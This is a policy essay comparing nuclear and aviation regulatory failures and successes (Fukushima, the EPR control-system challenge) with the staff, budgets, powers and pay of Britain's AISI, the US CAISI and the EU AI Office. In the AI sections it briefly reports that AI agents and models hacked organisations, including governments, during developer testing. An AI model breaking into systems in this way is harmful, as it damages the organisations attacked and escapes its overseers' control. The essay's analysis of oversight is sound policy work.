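Japan's parliament appointed an independent ten-person commission to investigate the Fukushima accident, including a seismologist, a chemist, two lawyers and two doctors. It held 900 hours of hearings and reported in July 2012. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission described the relationship between the regulator, NISA, and the plant's operator, TEPCO, as "regulatory capture", which roughly means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it is supposed to control.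 Scientific American's *Fukushima Disaster Blame Belongs with Top Leaders at Utilities, Government and Regulators* summarised the finding as long-standing collusion.

TEPCO argued that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. The commission rejected this and called the accident "clearly 'man-made'". It said the regulators and TEPCO had had several opportunities to take precautions and had "deliberately postponed decisions", as Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported.

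If NISA's officials deliberately postponed decisions, they must have known about at least some of the dangers, so better technical training alone would not have prevented the accident. They had legal authority over TEPCO, but the commission thought they had used or withheld it to suit themselves and the company.

Some of NISA's conduct does look like a lack of competence, though. It did not tell TEPCO to prepare for severe flooding, and it told every nuclear operator in the country that they did not need to plan for a complete loss of electrical power, which is more or less what then happened. NISA also had what the commission called a "negative attitude" to learning from regulators abroad. World Nuclear News' *Fukushima a disaster 'Made in Japan'* reports the commission's view that the accident might have been preventable if NISA had copied certain requirements from its American counterpart.

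It is hard to say how much of this was ignorance and how much was a wish to avoid trouble. The two probably reinforced each other, because a regulator without its own tsunami experts depends on the company's view, and a regulator that wants to avoid confronting the company has little use for experts who would tell it to. Japan is therefore poor evidence that more experts alone would have helped, since their superiors at NISA would also have had to be willing to listen.

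Naoto Kan, the prime minister during the Fukushima accident, appointed a separate committee of 12 under Yōtarō Hatamura, an emeritus professor who studied how accidents happen. *Lessons From Fukushima* recounts that Kan wanted it independent of the existing nuclear administration, which suggests that he already distrusted the officials in charge. A contributor to International House of Japan's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022) asked what the country had learned ten years later, and saw similar weaknesses in its response to COVID-19, such as a bureaucracy that could not switch quickly into emergency mode and conservatism that hindered partnerships between politicians and scientists. On that view, some of what went wrong at NISA was not specific to nuclear regulation.

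### The EPR: regulators who made a supplier change its design

The EPR is a large pressurised-water reactor developed by the French companies Areva and EDF. In the late 2000s France and Finland were each building one, and Britain was assessing the design before any were built there. British inspectors told the companies in January and March 2009 that they were worried about the control systems. On 16 April they raised a formal "regulatory issue", which could prevent approval of the design if the companies did not resolve it.

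The letter, HSE's *UK EPR Control and Instrumentation (C&I) Architecture Regulatory Issue RI-UKEPR-002* (2009), is a good example of challenge because it disputes specific claims. The EPR's main protection system, which would shut the reactor down in an emergency, ran on the Teleperm XS computer platform. A second platform, SPPA-T2000, ran much of the plant in normal operation and also provided backup protection. The companies claimed that the main system would fail only once in every 100,000 times it was needed, and the backup only once in every 10,000. Multiplied together, these figures mean that both would fail once in a billion times.

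HSE wrote that the individual figures would be very difficult, "if not impossible", to substantiate. Nuclear standards normally allowed a claim of no better than one in 10,000 for a computer system of this kind. As far as HSE knew, nobody had developed the backup platform to nuclear protection standards. HSE could compare the design with Sizewell B, a British station with one computerised protection system and another that used simpler hardware. For the most frequent faults, Sizewell B's operator had claimed that both systems would fail together once in 10 million times. The EPR's designers claimed that the chance of both their systems failing together was a hundred times lower, although both were computerised.

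Multiplying the two figures is valid only if the systems fail independently, and HSE doubted that these would. The same company had originally developed both, and they exchanged a lot of data. If one in a hundred failures of the main system came from a cause that also disabled the backup, both would fail together about once in 10 million times, a hundred times as often as the companies claimed. Making the backup more reliable would hardly help, because the shared cause would disable it anyway.

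HSE's inspectors also objected that less important systems could send commands to the most important one, the safety system. British practice was to let data flow only out of the safety system, so that a fault elsewhere could not spread into it. The design for Britain also lacked manual controls and displays built to the highest safety class. The inspectors argued that such equipment was practicable because the Finnish version had a hardware backup and both the Finnish and American versions had a display of the right class.

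The companies could not just claim lower reliability for the control systems. They had by then submitted an analysis of how far the estimated risk of the whole reactor depended on that reliability. It showed little or no room to use more believable figures without bringing the risk close to, or above, one of HSE's safety limits. The inspectors had therefore found a weakness in the argument that better paperwork would not have fixed.

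HSE had hired an outside contractor to help with its assessment and warned that further concerns might follow. But it based the objections in the letter on its own assessment. It suggested that a hardware backup might help resolve them and left the companies to work out a solution.

HSE sent a copy to the French regulator, ASN, and meant to share it with the American and Finnish regulators and with ASN's technical support organisation, IRSN. WISE, a group that campaigns against nuclear power, reports that the Finnish regulator, STUK, raised similar concerns publicly in early July, while ASN would not comment because it was still assessing the design. On 15 October ASN told EDF that it could not confirm the safety of the SPPA-T2000 platform. In their *Joint Regulatory Position Statement on the EPR Pressurised Water Reactor* (ASN, 2009), published on 2 November, HSE, ASN and STUK stated that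 the original design "doesn't comply with the independence principle", which requires that a safety system not fail together with the control system it backs up.

The three regulators did not reach their objection independently, so their agreement is less convincing than it looks. They had been exchanging information in a working group on the EPR, and OECD Nuclear Energy Agency (2020) traces their joint statement to a meeting of ASN's advisory committee. Such cooperation lets regulators share scarce expertise, but it might also lead them to make the same mistake.

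The companies changed the design. In Britain they agreed that data would flow only from the safety system to less important ones. They added a simple hard-wired control panel, lowered their reliability claims and made up the difference with a non-computerised safety system. World Nuclear News' *EPR system modifications satisfy UK regulator* reports that HSE was satisfied enough to close the issue, although some difficult actions remained. NucNet's *UK regulator says EPR design concerns have been addressed* dates this to mid-November (2010). A senior Areva executive welcomed the decision as a milestone and did not dispute the objection.

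In France, EDF instead copied some of the backup's protection functions onto the Teleperm XS platform, so that the reactor would still have them if SPPA-T2000 failed in certain accidents. After an analysis by IRSN and an opinion from its advisory committee, ASN lifted its reservations in April 2012, two and a half years after raising them. ASN (2012) noted that the American, British and Finnish regulators were continuing their own technical analysis.

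The two solutions are not obviously equivalent. Britain got a backup without computers, while France relied more heavily on a computer platform designed for nuclear use. The prediction that solutions might differ but would still lead to equally high levels of safety came from the regulators themselves, in their joint statement. Competent regulators can evidently agree that a design has a fault and disagree about how to fix it. The stage of construction may also have mattered, since France was already building its reactor while the changes in Britain were still only on paper.

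The British assessment continued despite the objection. HSE's assessor saw no reason, on control-system grounds, to keep the design out of the next stage while the companies worked on it. A regulator can be strict about a fault and still let other work continue, as long as it keeps the power to refuse approval at the end.

The EPR is the clearest success of the five cases because the inspectors' arguments are public, and the supplier accepted them and changed its design. But nobody can show that the changes prevented an accident, since the original design might have run for 60 years without both systems failing together.

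### What such cases can prove

Cases like these are good evidence of how oversight can fail. The 737 MAX shows that a regulator can have legal power and a staff of engineers and still not scrutinize a design properly, and Fukushima shows that a regulator can know about a danger and not act on it. The EPR shows that outsiders with a much smaller staff than the supplier's can find a serious weakness in a complex design. But none of these cases can show how much safer a competent overseer makes an industry, because people mostly investigate overseers after something has gone wrong.

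Suppose there are 100 overseers, some weak and some strong, and ten of them have a major accident. Inquiries find that eight of the ten were weak. Whether this is evidence that weak oversight makes accidents more likely depends on how many of the other 90 were also weak, which no inquiry examines.

| Weak overseers among the 100 | Accident rate, weak | Accident rate, strong | Weak compared with strong |
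|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 of 20 (40%) | 2 of 80 (2.5%) | 16 times as high |
| 50 | 8 of 50 (16%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 4 times as high |
| 80 | 8 of 80 (10%) | 2 of 20 (10%) | The same |

The ten inquiries are consistent with competence mattering enormously or not at all. The guidance that regulators write after accidents has the same limitation. In its guide to the intelligent-customer capability, ONR justifies its concern with contractors by listing events that decisions about contractors contributed to, including the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010, the Buncefield oil depot fire in 2005, and the construction of the Flamanville and Olkiluoto reactors. It does not list companies that managed their contractors just as badly and had no accident. Flamanville and Olkiluoto are the French and Finnish EPRs, so the same two projects can be cited as examples of failure with contractors and of success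 with control systems.

British inspectors found serious gaps in oversight expertise at Dounreay and at British Energy's two licensees, though none of the three licensees had a major accident. Nuclear Engineering International's *The strategy of closure* reports that after the 1999 audit, the inspectors told British Energy to stop its planned staff cuts until it could show that its forecasts of future work were reliable. Perhaps the inspectors stepped in early enough, or perhaps the gaps were less dangerous than they looked. A shortage of expertise probably seldom causes an accident by itself, since the equipment also has to fail or someone has to make a mistake at the wrong moment.

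The same difficulty applies to the FAA. In the letter accompanying JATR's findings, its chairman pointed out that only one passenger had died on an American airline in more than ten years. The FAA was delegating work to manufacturers for much of that time. The accident record doesn't show whether the FAA's oversight was mostly adequate or the manufacturers were good enough that its oversight seldom mattered.

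Hindsight also makes it harder to judge competence from failures. Investigators know which component failed, so the warning signs seem obvious to them, and an overseer who missed one fault after catching a hundred others may look incompetent. Successes are harder to see, because when a regulator asks a good question early, the designer may quietly change the drawing and nobody outside hears of it.

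Major accidents are so rare that a study comparing regulators' expertise with accident rates could miss a real difference in risk. Suppose a researcher followed 15 weak regulators and 15 strong ones for 30 years. If each weak regulator's industry had a major accident once in 500 years on average, and each strong regulator's once in 1,000, the expected number of accidents would be about 0.9 in the weak group and 0.45 in the strong group. The weak group would have a 40% chance of no accidents at all, even though its risk was twice as high.

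Counting faults would work better than counting accidents, because faults are much more common. Researchers could first measure the expertise of many regulators, then record which faults each one caught before a licensee or another regulator did. A single regulator could learn something more quickly by inserting known faults into old safety cases, giving the cases to assessors who had not seen them, and counting how many faults they find.

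## What government AI institutes have: staff, money and powers

Fault counts of that kind would be a good way to compare the government bodies that examine advanced AI, but outsiders mostly have to judge them by their staff, budgets, legal powers and published work. These show what a body has to work with, but are only weak evidence of how good it is. Still, the differences between the British, American and EU bodies are large enough to matter.

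### Britain's AI Security Institute

The British government set up AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. According to the OECD, it was the first government-backed body of its kind, and the United States, Japan, Canada, France, South Korea and Singapore modelled theirs on it. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in early 2025. A minister's statement in Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025* (2025) presented the new name as a better description of what the team had always done, while the OECD describes the change as a broader mandate. The institute works on serious risks with security implications, such as AI that helps people make chemical weapons, attack computer networks or commit fraud. It leaves bias and free speech to others, so it can hire for fewer subjects.

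Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the directors of the AI Security Institute (AISI), put its technical staff at more than 100 in their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Many of these staff came from AI companies, universities and non-profit laboratories. The AI minister, Narayan (2026), also spoke of "over a hundred" technical experts in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, so the public figure is only a minimum. The FAA office that supervised Boeing had 24 engineers. AISI has at least four times as many specialists, but they must cover several developers and seven research areas, including cyber misuse, safeguards, the control of misaligned models, and AI's influence on people's views.

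Suppose an institute has 100 staff who each work 44 weeks a year, for a total of 4,400 person-weeks. If testing one new model takes five people in each of four subjects three weeks, that is 60 person-weeks per model, or 720 a year for a dozen important models. Testing would then use about a sixth of the institute's time and leave the rest for building tests and doing research. These numbers are invented, and the calculation leaves out the main difficulty, which is that developers choose the release dates and staff who specialise in one subject, such as biology, can't do the tests in another, such as hacking.

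AISI's money is easier to trace. DSIT (2025), the science and technology department that then ran the institute, planned a budget of £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the following four years, enough to "maintain current operations". On 24 October 2026 the government announced another £120 million, equal to half the total planned for those four years. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) says the money is for testing new systems, research and technical standards. It doesn't say how many years the money covers, although it gives a smaller item, research on jobs, as an annual amount. AISI's annual budget would rise from £60 million to £100 million if the government spread the new money over the three financial years from April 2027, but only to £80 million if it spread the money over six.

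Besides its budget, AISI has priority access to a national computing programme worth more than £1.5 billion, though it shares this with other researchers. Some of its money goes outside the institute, including more than £15 million in research grants.

Even before the increase, AISI's budget was roughly what GRS, Germany's nuclear technical support organisation, had in 2015, ignoring inflation. AISI is also a technical support organisation, in that it analyses, tests and advises, but unlike GRS it has no regulator to advise.

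AISI wrote Inspect, a free software framework for testing models. Several other national institutes and independent evaluators use it, including some in the United States, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They add that AISI found dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before release. *Science* published its study of how conversational AI persuades people. Ministers say AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos model (*Security Minister's speech to CYBERUK 2026*, 2026) and that the models it tested that autumn included Google's Gemini 4 Argon (Muncaster, 2026, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*).

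All of this depends on the developers' goodwill. Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out that AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model, and it lost access to new models for 17 days in the autumn of 2026 after the White House intervened. In his October speech, Narayan recalled that Parliament's early laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when Britain appointed its first four factory inspectors. AISI, by contrast, already has inspectors but lacks a law that compels companies to give them access.

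### Should AISI become a regulator?

When asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions, ministers have for most of its existence described what it already does. The reply to a member of the House of Lords in October 2025 stressed its commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). In April 2026, Narayan said that regulators should deal with most AI systems where people use them, and that AISI's role was to build an evidence base for government decisions (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

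The tone changed that autumn, after AI agents had broken into several organisations' computers during testing. In September, Narayan (2026) wrote to a parliamentary committee that "the full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration. In October he promised to legislate wherever necessary.

*Guardrails for growth* (November 2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, praises AISI's expertise but lists ten gaps in the British system. Britain has no legal right of access to models, no independent check on developers' safety claims, no requirement for safety evidence before release, and no power to restrict or halt a model's deployment. These missing powers and safeguards correspond to the main things a site licence gives a nuclear regulator. The committee wants several kinds of law, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

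ControlAI, a campaign group that wants binding rules on advanced AI, proposes turning AISI into an independent regulator that can set and enforce safety standards. In *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right*, the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, explicitly opposes giving AISI regulatory powers. It proposes making AISI an independent technical body that improves evaluation methods, promotes international standards and supports outside assessors.

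The Tony Blair Institute's plan resembles the old French nuclear system, with experts outside the regulator, and ControlAI's resembles the merged authority that replaced it. Aghion and Tirole's model lends some support to keeping the roles apart, since developers may tell more to a body that cannot punish them. But if another part of government had the power to stop a model, developers would expect AISI's findings to reach it, and much of the extra candour would probably disappear. The new regulator would also need its own expertise to understand AISI's findings, and the country already has trouble finding enough specialists for one such body. The case for a single organisation therefore seems somewhat stronger for AI than for nuclear power, provided it publishes its experts' findings.

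The government has so far chosen neither. On 19 October it tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, with details to follow in secondary legislation after consultation (Telecompaper, *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*). Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, says the amendment would let the government inspect AI companies, test their systems, require them to test their own models, and penalise those that refuse. A developer could fall under the bill if, for example, an energy company relied on its model. These powers would belong to the government, and not necessarily to AISI.

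Smith objects that the government introduced the clause too late for proper scrutiny, and that it might delay Britain's access to the foreign models it depends on. She cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of releases in Britain compared with the United States, and 11% in the EU. The higher EU figure fits her argument, but Britain had no law on frontier models when those delays happened, so at least some of them must have had another cause.

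The fear of losing access still influences the cabinet. In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could cut the country off from the newest models (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is 'not something any one country could pass'*). A developer based in California can leave Britain out of a release, and Britain's market is small enough for some developers to consider it. That makes a power to refuse a model less useful. Nuclear inspectors rarely face this problem, because a company can't move its reactor to another country when it dislikes the rules.

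### The American centre

The US Commerce Department created its AI Safety Institute in late 2023, soon after Britain's, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. In August 2024 the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation, and said the centre would help American companies innovate. The centre kept its agreements with developers and its work on cyber and biological risks, and began to examine foreign models. In September 2025 it published a detailed evaluation that found models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, less capable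 than the best American ones and much easier to hijack.

A year later it had been renamed again, to CAISSI, and had little to show in public. In a November report, published by ABC News as *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), the Associated Press called it "tiny". The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget before the British increase. It had no permanent leader, so the head of NIST was also running it. It had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began to ask why.

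The centre's $10 million budget pays for very little of this work. If each specialist costs $250,000 a year with overheads, which is modest for the field, it would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. The dozen rounds of testing in the earlier calculation would then take about 41% of their time, compared with 16% at AISI. The budget probably understates the expertise the centre can draw on, because it can borrow experts from the rest of NIST and from the national laboratories, although they have other work to do. AISI can't borrow experts to the same extent.

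Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the centre's officials had recently been instructed to report informally to an office of the White House. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the industry. Supporters think the centre might gain influence, and perhaps money, by being closer to the president. Both could be right, since the White House could fund the centre better and also interfere with it more. The informality is itself worrying, because nobody outside can say who is entitled to change a finding. Nuclear regulators handle this with written rules on differing professional views.

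The administration has given few reasons for any of this. The White House did not answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the president's new Super Intelligence Force, a report on risks that he had commissioned from his science advisers, and his aim of keeping American leadership. In September Trump had asked the leading companies to carry out "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact, but his administration had not said how it would check that they did. A small centre that mostly advises is consistent with a policy of self-policing, but that policy does not explain why the centre should stop publishing.

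Members of Congress have been trying to establish the centre in law since 2024, when committees in both houses approved bills, but neither bill passed before that Congress ended. A statute would make it harder for a commerce secretary to abolish the centre or change its purpose with an announcement. It would not by itself give the centre power over developers, and these bills kept the centre's work voluntary. OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to ask for this, although a large developer may also prefer one federal examiner to fifty state ones.

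### The European AI Office

The European Commission set up the EU AI Office in 2024 as part of the Commission itself. Unlike the British and American bodies, the office enforces a law. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists, policy officials and people who promote research and innovation. Its headcount is therefore similar to AISI's, but far fewer of its staff could test a model themselves. Its AI safety unit is responsible for evaluating the most capable models. The Commission's general budget funds the office.

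The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has special rules for general-purpose models. It presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10²⁵ arithmetical operations to train it, and the Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The developer of such a model has to evaluate it, look for ways to make it misbehave, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025, although developers of models already on the market have until August 2027.

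The Act gives the Commission power to enforce these duties from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing other parts of the Act, mainly the rules for AI in sensitive uses such as recruitment and medical devices, but it did not propose delaying enforcement of these duties. The proposal would also make the office responsible for supervising products that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model.

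Under the EU AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine developers up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act does not require anyone to get permission before releasing a model, so the Commission's AI Office is less powerful than a nuclear regulator, which can keep a reactor from starting.

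The office's main product so far is a code of practice that explains how developers can comply. Independent experts drafted the code in a process the office organised, and published it in July 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and most other large Western developers signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under that chapter, a developer sends the office a report on a model's risks and the evidence that they are acceptable. The report is close to a safety case, and AISI has no legal right to anything similar.

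All three bodies sit in organisations that also promote AI. The Commission wants more European AI companies, and the US Commerce Department exists to help American business. In July 2026 the British government moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, together with AI strategy and responsibility for getting civil servants to use AI (*Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). ControlAI and the Tony Blair Institute disagree about AISI's powers, but both want it to be more independent, and this move brought it closer to the prime minister. Japan's nuclear regulator NISA is the standard example of the risk in such arrangements. There is no public evidence that AISI or the AI Office has softened a finding because its parent organisation promotes AI. Such an organisation also has less to influence in a body without decision-making powers. But the concern will grow if governments give these bodies the power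 to stop a release.

### Japan, South Korea, Singapore and Canada

Smaller institutes mostly rely on an existing research organisation. Japan placed its institute in a government agency for information technology in 2024, and South Korea placed its in a large state electronics laboratory later that year. Singapore gave the role to a centre at Nanyang Technological University, which had received 50 million Singapore dollars two years earlier. Canada announced its institute in November 2024 with 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and the national research council and a research charity do much of the work. Canada's 10 million Canadian dollars a year is less than the United States spends on its institute, but Canada's economy is much smaller.

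None of the four can refuse a frontier model. Korea comes closest to giving its institute a legal footing. Its AI law, in force since January 2026, provides for the institute and places safety duties on developers of very large models, but a ministry enforces the law and the fines are small. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties.

These arrangements are cheap, and they give each institute colleagues in related fields from the start. Cohen and Levinthal's work suggests that this may be enough for a small institute to understand and use larger institutes' findings. It is probably not enough to find faults that AISI has missed, so a small institute's agreement with a larger one shouldn't count as a second independent opinion.

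### The five abilities compared

Each of the five abilities of an intelligent customer has a rough counterpart in the work of these bodies.

| Ability | AISI | CAISSI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeing what needs doing | Chooses its own research topics and publishes many results | Has a national-security remit; current priorities mostly hidden | The law names the risks; the office can add models |
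| Specifying the work | Designs tests and the software for them | Designed published tests until 2026 | Law and code specify what developers must test |
| Setting standards | Can propose them | Can propose them, with NIST's help | Can enforce legal duties, but leaves many limits to developers |
| Supervising | Only if developers agree | Only if developers agree | Can demand documents and access |
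| Evaluating, then accepting or refusing | Evaluates; cannot refuse | Evaluates, but no longer in public; cannot refuse | Can restrict or withdraw a model; little record of evaluating |

Of the three bodies, the AI Security Institute (AISI) offers the best public evidence that it can identify what work is needed. For example, it measured how far freely downloadable models lag behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, and found a gap of four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. Developers have little reason to commission that study, but ministers need the answer because it shows roughly how long the country has to prepare between a closed model learning to do something dangerous and a freely downloadable one matching it. In Brussels, a computing threshold automatically identifies some of the models that need attention. The EU AI Office therefore needs less expertise,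 but it still needs staff who would notice a dangerous model below the threshold. Outsiders can't see which dangers any of the three considered and dropped, or what AISI and CAISI do in secret with the intelligence services.

To specify work, an institute has to turn a vague worry into a test that someone can run. AISI's Inspect framework is good evidence of this skill, because many other evaluators chose it when they were free to use something else. But their choice is evidence about the software, and a well-built test can still measure the wrong thing. The DeepSeek evaluation shows that the American centre could do this work in 2025. Its published work no longer shows whether the people who designed the evaluation are still there. Outside experts wrote most of the AI Office's specification, so the code is better evidence of their skill than of the skill of the office's own staff.

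The third ability, setting standards, is weak everywhere. AISI has published a first view of the areas where it wants technical standards to improve, and part of its new money is for this work. But the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee puts first on its list of gaps that Britain has not defined which harms and levels of risk are acceptable. When British inspectors challenged the EPR, they could show that more believable figures would bring the reactor close to a numerical safety limit. An AISI tester who finds that a model can help a novice with half the steps of making a dangerous virus has no such limit to compare the result with. Europe has a law, but under the code developers largely define their own levels of acceptable risk. The office then has to judge whether these are good enough, and nobody outside knows how strictly it does so.

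Supervision during development matters because models can cause harm before they are released. Muncaster notes that models had hacked organisations, including governments, while their developers were still testing them. A body that first sees a model shortly before launch would have been too late. AISI describes its access to developers' methods as "privileged", which suggests that it sees some work in progress, but the companies decide how much. The committee includes weak controls on training and on developers' internal use of models among the ten gaps it identifies. The AI Office can demand documents about these stages, and developers must report serious incidents to it, but it has to know what to ask for and has no staff stationed at the companies. Outsiders can't see what the voluntary agreements promise in practice, which is one of the most important pieces of information they lack.

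The fifth ability has two parts, and no body has clearly shown both. AISI is best at the first, challenge, which requires finding real faults in finished models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that its staff have found dozens of vulnerabilities. That figure comes from the government's own accounts, though, and as with most evidence about overseers, nobody knows how many faults they missed. AISI also can't insist on a repair. The committee warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. Outsiders can't tell how often a developer delayed a release because of AISI's findings, since both sides have reasons to keep this private.

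CAISI can't refuse a model either, and unlike AISI, it no longer has publicity as a substitute. A developer that ignores a published warning at least risks embarrassment.

The AI Office can refuse, but its powers are only four months old, and it has yet to build a public record of finding faults in frontier models. It can start by asking for documents, which takes less skill than testing, but a serious dispute would take much more skill. A developer with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion, and would almost certainly challenge the fine in the EU's courts. The developer could then send the people who built the model to explain why the office's evaluation was wrong, and the office would need someone able to answer them.

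## Recruiting against industry pay

Someone with the expertise to challenge a developer's engineers could usually work for the developer instead, and would earn far more. Governments have tried to recruit such people with pay supplements, faster hiring and appeals to public service.

### What AISI pays

The AI Security Institute (AISI) says in its 2026 adverts that most technical offers fall between £65,000 and £145,000 a year. *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio*, an advert with a September 2026 deadline, sets out the scale. Each salary consists of civil service base pay and a "technical allowance". AISI's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the allowance as part of a person's pay. The government contributes 28.97% of base pay towards a pension, but nothing on the allowance.

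| Level | Base pay | Technical allowance | Total salary | Employer's pension contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | £65,000–£75,000 | £11,500 |
| 4 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | £85,000–£95,000 | £13,700 |
| 5 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | £105,000–£115,000 | £17,900 |
| 6 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | £125,000–£135,000 | £21,600 |
| 7 | £74,605 | £70,395 | £145,000 | £21,600 |

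At level 7 the allowance is almost half the salary. The pension contribution brings the package to about £166,600. If the government paid 28.97% on the whole salary, including the allowance, it would contribute £42,000 instead of £21,600.

The allowance lets AISI pay far more than the normal rate for a grade without changing the grade. But a cut in the allowance can also offset a rise in base pay. In an earlier advert, the AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist- Strategic Awareness*, the top level had a base of £68,770 and an allowance of £76,230, which also add up to £145,000. Base pay has since risen by £5,835 and the allowance has fallen by the same amount, so someone at the top level gained about £1,700 a year in pension contributions but their total salary did not change. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director* (2025) advert had already given £145,000 as the usual limit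 for senior technical staff in August 2025, though AISI was willing to consider more for that post.

The pension is better than most private ones because the main civil service scheme promises an income for life. A member earns 2.32% of pensionable pay each year, so a year at level 7 adds roughly £1,730 to an annual pension that rises with prices. This is worth a lot to someone who stays for decades, but it probably matters less to a 28-year-old engineer who is paying London rent and plans to stay for two years.

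AISI pays well by the standards of public research. In August 2026 the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, advertised research associate posts at about £45,500 to £51,500 and senior research associate posts at up to about £58,500. AISI's lowest technical level starts above that, so it should be able to compete for university researchers.

### What companies offer in London

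AISI competes for staff most closely with AI companies' safety teams, which want people with much the same skills. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* is for a researcher to test how AI systems might evade safety measures, and its *Software Engineer, Safeguards Infrastructure* (2026) is for an engineer to build systems that oversee models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Training* and *Software Engineer, Model Deployment* are less comparable because they involve building and running the models, but many of AISI's engineers could do such work.

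| London post | Advertised salary | Multiple of AISI's top salary |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, alignment research | £260,000–£370,000 | 1.8–2.6 |
| Anthropic, safeguards engineering | £255,000–£325,000 | 1.8–2.2 |
| OpenAI, model training | £170,000–£445,000 | 1.2–3.1 |
| OpenAI, software engineering | £194,000–£280,000 | 1.3–1.9 |

These figures exclude the shares that both companies also offer. They are advertised ranges rather than actual pay, and companies revise them. Anthropic's *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science, London*, another version of the alignment advert, gives £250,000 to £270,000. Even on that lower range, a new researcher would earn at least £105,000 more than anyone on AISI's standard scale.

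The gap is probably wider for mid-career researchers. Anthropic asks for "some experience" of AI research projects, which might put a candidate at level 5 in AISI, on about £110,000. That person would earn more than twice as much at Anthropic.

Tax and pensions narrow the gap a little. At the standard 2026 rates in England, and before pension contributions, someone on £145,000 takes home about £89,000 and someone on £260,000 about £150,000, so a £115,000 gap in salary becomes a £61,000 gap in take-home pay. OpenAI contributes only 4% of salary to pensions in Britain, according to its *Network Engineer*, or about £6,800 on the lowest salary for its training researchers. Counting pensions, that lowest offer is worth only 6% more than AISI's top level, though someone good enough for AISI's top level would be unlikely to start at the bottom of OpenAI's range.

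Shares can easily outweigh all of this. If a company added £150,000 of shares a year (an invented figure, since the adverts don't give one) to a £260,000 salary, the total would be 2.8 times AISI's top salary. Shares can lose value, and employees usually have to stay for some time to receive them all. But even with the shares counted at half their price, the total would be more than twice AISI's top salary.

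### American and European limits

The United States has a stricter ceiling. Most federal employees cannot earn more than $197,200 in 2026, though a separate scale for senior scientists goes up to $228,000. NIST, which houses CAISI, has its own pay bands but much the same limits. At $1.30 to the pound, the lower ceiling is about £152,000, close to AISI's top salary. At the same rate, Anthropic's lower London range starts at $325,000, 1.6 times the lower federal ceiling, and American offers are often higher than London ones. CAISI therefore offers roughly the same pay as AISI in a market where companies often pay more.

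The EU AI Office mostly pays its technical staff on the European Commission's existing grades. In 2024 it recruited technology specialists as contract agents, starting on basic pay of roughly €4,000 to €6,000 a month, depending on experience. It advertised the post of lead scientific adviser at a much higher grade, AD13, which pays about €13,500 to €15,000 a month (€162,000 to €180,000 a year). EU staff pay an EU tax on their salaries instead of national income tax, and many of those who move to Brussels receive an extra 16% for living abroad, so they take home more than one might expect from these figures. Still, the adviser's pay is near AISI's top level, while the specialists, who would have to do most of the testing, started well below AISI's middle levels.

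### Hiring without an open competition

A government can also lose a candidate by hiring slowly. British departments have to select civil servants on merit after a fair and open competition, which can often take months, according to Civil Service World's *Civil service recruitment rules eased to help plug Brexit skills gaps*. AI specialists are used to starting work about a week after applying, according to *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) by the Civil Service Commission, the independent regulator that enforces the rule on open competition.

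The law lets the commission make exceptions when the needs of the civil service justify them. The commission defines ten kinds, including temporary appointments, secondments and highly specialist skills, and departments can use most of them without its approval. But the commission has to approve any appointment by exception that lasts more than two years or pays at least the minimum salary for the second band of the senior civil service, normally directors. That minimum was £97,000, according to Owen's *Exceptions to recruitment on merit*. Salaries at AISI's three highest levels are all above that, so the institute would have needed separate approval for almost every senior specialist it wanted to hire this way.

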